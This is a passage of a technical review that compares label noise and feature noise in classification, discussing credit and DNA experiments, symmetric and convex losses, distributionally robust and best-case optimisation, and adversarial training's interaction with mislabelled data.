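Extra features don't always add protection, since some may be useless. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tests TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables that can classify new data without further training. On synthetic data, its performance stayed high as the researchers added irrelevant features, correlated features and wrong labels, and it continued to give more attention weight to the informative features. But adding irrelevant features leaves the useful ones intact, so this is a weaker test than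 corrupting the useful features.

### Credit records

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) compares the two kinds of noise on loan data. The task is to predict which borrowers will default, using about 28,600 records with 14 features. About 22% of borrowers in the original data defaulted. Maurino corrupted the training data, tested on clean data, and measured the F1 score for detecting defaulters.

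For label noise, he swapped 30% or 50% of the labels. For feature noise, he replaced 30% or 50% of one feature's values, repeated this for each feature, and averaged the results. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | No added noise | 30% of labels | 30% of one feature | 50% of labels | 50% of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
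| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Label noise lowered every score, while noise in one feature usually made little difference or appeared to help. But the labels were corrupted far more heavily than the features. Corrupting half the values of one feature out of 14 changes less than 4% of all feature values. Swapping half of the labels at random leaves no relation between features and labels, so no method could learn from them. The 30% columns are a fairer comparison, but they still compare noise in the only label each patient has with noise in one of many features.

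The apparent benefits of feature noise are doubtful. Duplicating 30% of the rows raised the score of linear discriminant analysis from 0.83 to 0.96. Maurino suggests that such changes can help models generalise. However, linear discriminant analysis depends only on the class averages, the spread of the features and the class sizes, and duplicating random rows hardly changes these. The increase more likely comes from some other difference between the clean run and the corrupted runs, so the scores without added noise may not be a sound baseline.

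The averages also hide large differences between features. With noise in 30% of the income values, naive Bayes scored 0.12 and the neural network 0.56, while logistic regression scored 0.93. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) uses the same error-injection software on two datasets and 14 models. It warns that the same type of error can harm one model but not another, or harm a model on one dataset but not on another. The profile it proposes therefore measures how performance changes as errors in particular features increase, and whether the decline is linear.

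### DNA sequences

In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) varied both kinds of noise over almost their whole range. Their classifiers predicted which of three viruses a 101-base piece of DNA came from: an adenovirus, the virus that causes COVID-19, or the related SARS virus. They trained a Bayes classifier, a small neural network, a decision tree and a random forest on 5,869 simulated pieces, and tested them on 6,000 others, which they left uncorrupted. Without added noise, the classifiers were correct about 74% to 86% of the time.

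For feature noise, each base in the training data was changed with a fixed probability. As that probability increased, accuracy fell roughly linearly, at about the same rate for all four classifiers, until the probability reached 75%. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the classifiers began to label almost everything as adenovirus.

In the dose table, 75% is the point where no information about the original base remains. If each base changes with a probability of 75% and the three alternatives are equally likely, all four bases are equally likely afterwards, whatever the original was. The classifiers used the frequencies of three-base sequences, whose differences fade faster but vanish at the same point. This complete loss of information at 75% also explains why the drop stayed there when Karr and Ruane used longer pieces of DNA or started from training data that they had already degraded.

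When some of the pieces were left clean, agreement among the classifiers broke down only if the share of corrupted pieces and the share of changed bases both reached about 75%. Otherwise, the clean pieces were enough to learn from.

Uneven corruption had a different effect. When two viruses had degraded training data and the third had clean data, the classifiers increasingly assigned all test pieces to the third. The clean test pieces, whichever virus they came from, resembled the clean training examples more than the degraded ones. A clinic could have the same problem if it measured its healthy patients with a good sensor and its sick patients with a bad one.

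The results for wrong labels were less regular. The decision tree's predictions hardly changed, the random forest's began to shift when about 75% of labels were wrong, and the neural network's were erratic throughout. The classifiers agreed least when somewhat below 75% of labels were wrong. This fits the fact that, with three classes, random flips remove all information from the labels when 67% of them are wrong.

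In a final experiment, Karr and Ruane mixed the two kinds of noise. They selected some of the training pieces, mislabelled a share of these and changed bases in the other selected pieces. They then counted the test pieces that the neural network, the decision tree and the random forest all classified the same way. With little noise of either kind, the count was about 3,900 of the 6,000.

| Corrupted training data | 5% of bases changed in affected pieces | 85% of bases changed in affected pieces |
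|---|---|---|
| 90% of pieces mislabelled, 5% with changed bases | 1,555 | 2,031 |
| 5% of pieces mislabelled, 90% with changed bases | 3,886 | 1,188 |

Karr and Ruane fitted a linear model to 25 such combinations and inferred that mislabelling is more disruptive than changing bases, although the effect was not statistically significant. The table suggests that this depends on how many bases are changed. Mislabelling was much worse than changing 5% of the bases, but not as bad as changing 85%. A model that gives each kind of noise one average effect can't represent this reversal.

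Agreement is also an imperfect measure of harm. When the training data are bad enough, all the classifiers may predict adenovirus for every input, so their agreement rises again even though most of their predictions are wrong.

### Is label noise more harmful?

In a survey of deep learning with noisy labels, Algan and Ulusoy (2019) write that feature noise and label noise can both significantly reduce performance, but that label noise "is considered to be more harmful". The usual explanation is that an example has many features, some of which matter little, but only one label, which always matters.

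This is a reasonable rule of thumb for training data with several useful features, when the nominal noise rates are equal and the test data are clean. Maurino's results and those of Nettleton and colleagues both fit it, although the amounts of noise used in both studies favour the claim. It is not a general law, because Quinlan's exception for noise in many features and the reversal in the DNA experiment both contradict it.

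The claim also doesn't cover noise present when the classifier is in use, which affects features but not labels. In experiments by Nettleton and colleagues, corrupting half of the feature values lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes by 2 points when the noise was in the training data and by 16 points when it was in the test data. A clinic choosing between paying for better diagnoses in its training records and paying for better sensors in daily use should consider this difference before assuming that labels matter most.

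### Different learners, not different losses

These experiments mostly compare learners, which differ in much more than their loss. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, doesn't minimise a loss. Of the four learners that Nettleton and colleagues compared, only the SVM uses the hinge loss, and it is also the only one with a linear score.

The SVM's collapse under label noise is therefore poor evidence against the hinge loss. A symmetric loss would also have failed, because flipping half of the larger class's labels reduces that class's weight in the noisy risk to zero and leaves only the smaller class to fit.

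Studies that do vary the loss usually consider one kind of noise. The image benchmarks for label-robust losses corrupt the labels and keep the images clean. *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines* (Asimit, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2021) changes how an SVM is trained to protect it against feature noise. It does not cover label noise, because its probabilistic arguments do not extend easily to that case. One of its two methods concentrates on the largest losses, which could be dangerous when confidently classified patients have wrong labels.

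To compare losses fairly, researchers would have to train the same model with each loss on the same data, tune every version equally well, vary the amount of each kind of noise separately, and test on both clean and noisy features. *rSDNet* (2026) partly does this by changing a neural network's loss to protect the network against both wrong labels and adversarial inputs. However, adversarial inputs are worst-case changes, while the experiments above used random feature errors.

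## Can one loss handle both kinds of noise?

A symmetric loss protects a classifier against random label flips. A convex loss that curves upwards turns random errors in the features into a penalty on large weights. No function of the margin has both properties, so a single loss can handle both kinds of noise only in certain situations or with a separate penalty.

### Why symmetry and curvature conflict

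If a loss is symmetric, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Taking the second derivative of both sides gives

ℓ″(z) = −ℓ″(−z).

Small random errors in the features add about ½s²|w|²ℓ″(z) to a patient's average loss, where s² is the variance of the error in each feature. Under a symmetric loss, this term changes sign with the margin, so a penalty on large weights at a margin of 2 becomes an equal reward for them at −2. A convex loss never has a negative second derivative, so the only symmetric convex losses are straight lines, such as the unhinged loss. For these the added term is zero, and large weights are not penalised.

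The table gives the average loss when the errors in the score are normally distributed. Doubling the weights of a linear score quadruples the variance of its errors, so the last two columns compare two rules that give the patient the same margin, one with weights twice as large as the other's.

| Loss and margin | No errors | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, z = 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
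| Logistic, z = −2 | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.36 |
| Sigmoid, z = 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Sigmoid, z = −2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Under the logistic loss, larger weights cost both patients the same amount. Under the sigmoid loss, they lower the misclassified patient's average loss.

The rewards don't usually outweigh the penalties. If 80% of patients have a margin of 2 and 20% have a margin of −2, the rewards cancel a quarter of the penalties. But wrong labels make more of the recorded margins negative, so the rewards cancel more of the penalties.

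A clinic that keeps its noisy sensor doesn't need the penalty to find the right rule, provided it has plenty of data. It can treat the readings as the features. If labels flip at a rate r that doesn't depend on the readings, the symmetry theorem applies to them directly:

risk with both kinds of noise = (1 − 2r) × risk with feature noise only + rC.

With a symmetric loss, the clinic therefore chooses the same rule it would have chosen from the same readings with correct labels, and that is the rule it wants for that sensor. The loss is not enough on its own when data are scarce, when the clinic will switch to a better sensor, or when an attacker may change the readings after training.

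### Preparing for the worst or assuming the best

Optimisation researchers face a more general version of this conflict. A distributionally robust method chooses the rule with the lowest average loss under the worst of a set of distributions close to the training data. An optimistic method uses the best distribution in the set instead, so it selects the rule and a favourable distribution together.

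For example, suppose three patients have recorded margins of 10, 2 and −10, and one of their labels may be wrong. The table gives their hinge losses.

| Labels | z = 10 | z = 2 | z = −10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Worst case: flip the first | 11 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Best case: flip the third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case keeps the large loss and adds another. The best case treats the large loss as a recording error and removes it.

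Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, relate the choice to when the error occurs. If the training data are accurate but conditions may change afterwards, the change can affect the finished rule where it is weakest, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst case. If the errors are already in the training data, they occurred before the rule existed and can't depend on it. The data also still contain information about the true distribution, so a statistician can try to correct the errors, which leads to the best-case form.

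Sensor errors can occur before or after training, so the choice between the worst case and the best case depends on more than whether the noise is in the features or the labels.

Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the best-case form with an estimator by Jiang and Xie. The task is to estimate a typical value θ from n readings by minimising a weighted sum of squared distances. The method may choose the weights too, as long as their reciprocals add up to n². The most favourable weights are inversely proportional to each reading's distance from θ. Substituting them turns the objective into

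(|θ − x₁| + … + |θ − xₙ|)² / n²,

which is lowest at the median. For readings of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 90, the ordinary average is 23.2, while the best-case estimate is 7. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that the best-case form recovers many estimators from robust statistics, the field that deals with outliers and contaminated data.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the best-case form isn't robust in its own right. Its minimum is an optimistic estimate of the loss, not an upper bound on it, and its supporters defend it mainly by showing that it reproduces methods already known to work.

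The worst-case form has a problem of its own. If an attacker can move a share α of the population anywhere, the worst average loss is at least

(1 − α) × average training loss + α × largest possible loss.

For an unbounded loss this is infinite, however small α is. Under the sigmoid loss, the second term is at most α.

Chan and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two forms to missing assumptions about the true distribution. If that distribution could be anything, no method can tell whether a marker of 90 is a typing error or a genuine reading. If the clinic knows that markers follow a normal distribution, it can rule out distributions with many extreme values, and the worst-case method then no longer tends to emphasise high-loss examples.

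The best-case form has a guarantee for estimating an average, but not for classification. Blanchet and colleagues derive this guarantee from work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt. It requires the true distribution to have thin tails and the method to consider only distributions whose average would change little if one removed a small share of the data. The method's error then has the best possible dependence on the contamination rate, the sample size and the number of features.

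### Discounting suspicious examples

The two forms can agree under the 0-1 loss. *Curriculum Loss* (Lyu and Tsang, 2019) builds on a theorem by Hu and colleagues about an attacker who changes how much each example counts, within a budget. All errors have the same 0-1 loss, so the attacker can raise the total only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. A rule with a higher error before the attack also has a higher error after it, until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Minimising the ordinary error therefore also minimises the worst-case error, even if the attacker's budget is unknown.

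Lyu and Tsang see this as a reason to use the 0-1 loss when labels are wrong, because the clean distribution is one of the possible reweightings of the noisy one. But the worst-case error is only an upper limit on the clean error. If 30% of sick patients' labels flip and no others do, the rule with the fewest errors on the noisy labels has a shifted boundary, even though, by the theorem, it also has the lowest worst-case error. Reweighting also can't fully represent sensor errors, since it can't create readings that are absent from the data.

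Because the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise, Lyu and Tsang propose the curriculum loss, which is a best-case method. In its simplest version, it decides which examples to keep so as to minimise

max(total loss of the kept examples, number of discarded examples).

If five patients have hinge losses of 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 11, the best choice is to discard the last one, which reduces the total from 12.7 to 1.7. This choice is quick to find by sorting the losses and keeping the smallest ones up to a threshold. Another version, for high noise rates, removes a larger share of the examples that look mislabelled.

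*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) presents ANTIDOTE, a newer, similar method that in effect identifies mislabelled examples during training and forgets them. The paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the true labels are the only solution to ANTIDOTE's training problem.

Feature noise makes this kind of discounting riskier. A sick patient with a correct label can have a large loss because the sensor read 5 instead of 9. Discarding her record may help if the clinic will later use an accurate sensor. But if the clinic keeps the faulty one, it will see more patients like her, and a rule trained without them will underestimate the chance that a patient with a low reading is sick.

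### The centroid rule under both kinds of noise

The unhinged loss avoids the conflict between symmetry and curvature because it has no curvature. With a penalty on the squared weights, it gives the centroid rule, whose weights are proportional to m, the average of yx, where y is the label and x is the feature vector.

Symmetric label noise at rate r multiplies m by 1 − 2r, and sensor errors that average zero leave it unchanged. If the sensor errors depend on neither the labels nor the label flips, both results still hold when the two kinds of noise occur together. With unlimited data, the clinic gets the same rule as it would from clean records, without needing to know how much noise of either kind there is.

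Both kinds of noise still increase the amount of data the rule needs. A marker might average 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. If 20% of labels flip and the sensor adds errors with variance 1, estimating m to the same relative precision takes about seven times as many patients as it would without noise.

The larger drawback is that the centroid rule ignores how the features vary together. Suppose sick patients average (1, 0.5) on two markers and healthy patients average (−1, −0.5). Within each class, both markers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because dehydration raises both. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, the best rule gives the second marker a negative weight, because that marker mostly measures dehydration.

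| Rule | Weights | Error on accurate features |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | (2, −1) | 13.2% |
| First marker only | (1, 0) | 15.9% |
| Centroid rule | (1, 0.5) | 19.1% |

The centroid rule does worse here than a rule that ignores the second marker. It also can't distinguish the two earlier clinics whose readings have the same distribution, one with a noisy second sensor and the other with a second marker that actually varies more. It uses equal weights in both clinics, which is right for accurate readings only in the clinic with the noisy sensor.

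The squared loss takes the correlations into account. For a linear score without an offset, its best weights under both kinds of noise are

(1 − 2r)(A + S)⁻¹m,

where A is the matrix of average products of the accurate features and S is the covariance matrix of the sensor's errors. Label noise again changes only the length of the weight vector. A clinic that keeps its sensor can use these weights as they are. A clinic that will switch to an accurate sensor can subtract S, if it knows S, and so recover the direction A⁻¹m. In the dehydration example, this is (2, −1), the best rule.

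So in a linear model, one loss can handle symmetric label noise and additive feature noise together if the clinic knows the size of its sensor errors. It doesn't need to know the label-noise rate. But minimizing the squared loss can still produce an inaccurate classifier, as it did on Long and Servedio's four points even with clean labels.

### A bounded loss at the reduced margin

An obvious way to address both wrong labels and worst-case changes to the features is to apply a bounded loss to the margin that remains after an attack. The bound limits the influence of a wrong label.

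This combination can arise from the 0-1 loss itself. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) studies the 0-1 loss when an attacker can move patients by a limited average distance ε. The attacker changes the most predictions by moving the patients closest to the boundary. For a linear rule, minimising the resulting error is equivalent to minimising

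ε‖w‖\* + average of min(1, max(0, 1 − z)).

The second term is a ramp loss that reaches its maximum at a margin of 0 instead of −1. It is bounded but not symmetric, because its values at z and −z add up to 2 when z = 0 but to 1 when z > 1.

The effect of this asymmetry is easiest to see when each patient has a separate limit. Let ρ be the most by which the attacker can lower a margin. Under the worst-case 0-1 loss, a patient whose score is within ρ of zero counts as an error whichever label she has. If labels flip at rate r,

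noisy worst-case error = (1 − 2r) × clean worst-case error + r × (1 + share of patients within ρ of the boundary).

Label noise therefore adds a penalty for patients near the boundary, which can change which of two rules ranks higher. In the table, rule A classifies everyone correctly but leaves many patients within the attacker's reach. Rule B leaves fewer patients within reach but misclassifies others.

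| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, far from the boundary | 0% | 12% |
| Correct, within the attacker's reach | 20% | 10% |
| Worst-case error with clean labels | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Worst-case error with 10% of labels flipped | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| Worst-case error with 40% of labels flipped | 52.0% | 48.4% |

Once more than about 14% of labels flip, the clinic would choose rule B, although rule A is better with and without an attacker. Label noise doesn't always cause such a reversal. In the earlier two-feature example, where the weights (1, 0) had a lower worst-case error than (2, 1), the ranking stays the same at any noise rate below one half.

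A clinic can avoid the problem by separating the two goals. It can minimise

symmetric loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures how easily an attacker can change the predictions but doesn't use the labels. Label noise multiplies the variable part of the first term by 1 − 2r and leaves the penalty unchanged. Training on noisy labels with a penalty weight of (1 − 2r)λ therefore gives the same rule as training on clean labels with a weight of λ. In the table, using the share of patients within reach as the penalty and a weight of 1 gives totals of 20% and 22% on clean labels. At 40% noise, a weight of 0.2 gives 44.0% and 44.4%, so rule A is ahead again.

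TRADES has a label-free second term of this kind, but its first term is usually cross-entropy, which isn't symmetric. With a symmetric loss in its place, the guarantee would hold for the classifier with the lowest expected loss, though not for what a deep network learns in practice. The clinic would also have to know the noise rate or choose the weight on clean validation data.

### Preparing for flipped labels in the worst case

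Bertsimas and colleagues instead apply the worst case to labels as well as features. Their method assumes that up to Γ of the recorded labels could be wrong and minimises the total loss after the most damaging Γ flips.

For the logistic loss, flipping a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−z)) to log(1 + e^z), an increase of exactly z. The most damaging flips are therefore those of the most confident correct predictions, and the objective becomes

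total logistic loss + sum of the Γ largest positive margins.

The method thus penalises confidence. If every margin is moderate, no single flipped label can raise the loss much. With the hinge loss, flipping a label adds 2z when the margin z is between 0 and 1, and 1 + z when it is larger.

A bounded loss has almost the opposite effect to the worst-case method, which protects against further label flips but doesn't reduce the influence of flips already in the data. If a very sick patient is wrongly labelled "healthy" and so has a margin of −10, the sigmoid loss limits her contribution to 1. The worst-case method keeps her full hinge loss of 11, because flipping her label would lower the total loss, and it may add a penalty for a correctly labelled patient with a margin of 10.

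Long and Servedio's four-point example illustrates the consequence with γ = 0.02 and 10% of labels flipped. Under the logistic loss, the best weights are (2.45, 9.27). Allowing for the worst flips of another 10% of the labels changes them to about (0.51, 5.0), but the rule still misclassifies both penalizers. A rule trained with a symmetric loss would classify them correctly.

To protect against both kinds of error, Bertsimas and colleagues combine the label flips with changes to the features. If the attacker can lower a patient's margin z by ρ, her loss becomes ℓ(z − ρ) with her recorded label and ℓ(−z − ρ) after a flip. When ρ is 1, a patient with a margin of 2 has a hinge loss of 0 if her label stays the same and 4 if it flips.

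In their synthetic experiment, they compared four versions of a support vector machine.

| Version | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.57% |
| Robust to feature changes | 2.52% |
| Robust to label flips | 2.40% |
| Robust to both | 2.36% |

The four versions rank in the order one would hope for, and the gain from using both protections is almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. But that gain is 0.21 percentage points, or about one prediction in 480, and most of it comes from the protection against label flips. The experiment also doesn't separate the two kinds of noise cleanly. Bertsimas and colleagues added outliers with random labels to the training data, so the same examples had unusual features and unreliable labels. A natural remedy would be to discount such outliers with a bounded loss, but all four versions use the hinge loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether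 that would have done better.

They also tested their methods on 75 real datasets from the public UCI repository. Adding robustness to an unregularised support vector machine, logistic regression or decision tree improved accuracy on most of them. The gains were largest on difficult problems with many features, where support vector machines improved by an average of 5.3%, logistic regression by 4.0% and decision trees by only 1.3%.

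These results are better evidence that the methods generalise well than that they tolerate noise, since nobody knows how many labels or features in the datasets are wrong. A standard penalty might have produced part of the gains over unregularised models, because protection against feature changes works much like ordinary regularisation and the penalty on large margins also limits the weights.

For the hinge loss, the formulation can also take a long time to solve, because it needs yes-or-no variables to record which part of the loss curve each patient is on. Nejati's *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines* removes nearly half of these variables from existing label-robust models without losing accuracy. It treats feature errors separately, with one set of possible changes for the whole dataset, and reports that the new methods run up to twice as fast as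 earlier ones.

### Adversarial training on wrong labels

Adversarial training usually minimises the worst-case version of cross-entropy, which is unbounded, so we might expect it to cope badly with wrong labels. Suppose an attacker can lower every margin by 1. The attack then raises the logistic loss of a mislabelled patient with a margin of −4 by 0.99, over 30 times the increase of 0.03 for a correctly labelled patient with a margin of 4.

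But adversarial training also makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because the network has to give the same prediction everywhere within the attack radius of each training example. Suppose one patient has a marker of 9.0 and a correct "sick" label, and another has a marker of 9.4 and a wrong "healthy" label. An ordinary network can fit both by predicting "healthy" only in a small interval around 9.4. An adversarially trained network with an attack radius of 0.3 would have to predict "sick" from 8.7 to 9.3 and "healthy" from 9.1 to 9.7. These intervals overlap, so no rule can fit both labels throughout.

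*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports on memorisation without an attacker in simple neural networks trained on data with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest. Accuracy on clean test labels peaked between the third and sixth passes. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

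Adversarial training can slow this process, but it doesn't always prevent it. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues gave every training image a random label. The standard method failed to fit these labels, but TRADES fitted them. A network can therefore have enough capacity to memorise random labels even under attack. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (2021), Jianing Zhu and colleagues found that wrong labels did less harm to adversarial training than to ordinary training. They also found that an image is likely to be mislabelled if the attacker can overturn its recorded label in a single step, which gives a way to detect wrong labels.

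When a network memorises a wrong label, its accuracy under attack can fall far more than its ordinary accuracy. In the example with one marker, a tiny "healthy" interval around 9.4 affects almost no new patients, but an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can move any patient between 9.1 and 9.7 into it. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Amartya Sanyal and colleagues (2020) identify memorised label noise as one cause of vulnerability to attacks. They also found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them.

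*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that memorisation can severely harm a network's robustness on new images in a simplified image model. The theorem concerns "unlearnable" training images, which are correctly labelled but lack a feature that the network can learn robustly. If a small share of the training images are unlearnable, adversarial training learns the useful feature from the others but also memorises incidental noise in at least one unlearnable image. The network's error under attack is then close to zero on the training images but at least about one half on new ones, no better than guessing between two classes. Mislabelled images may cause the same failure, because a network can fit them only by memorising their incidental details, but the theorem doesn't cover them.
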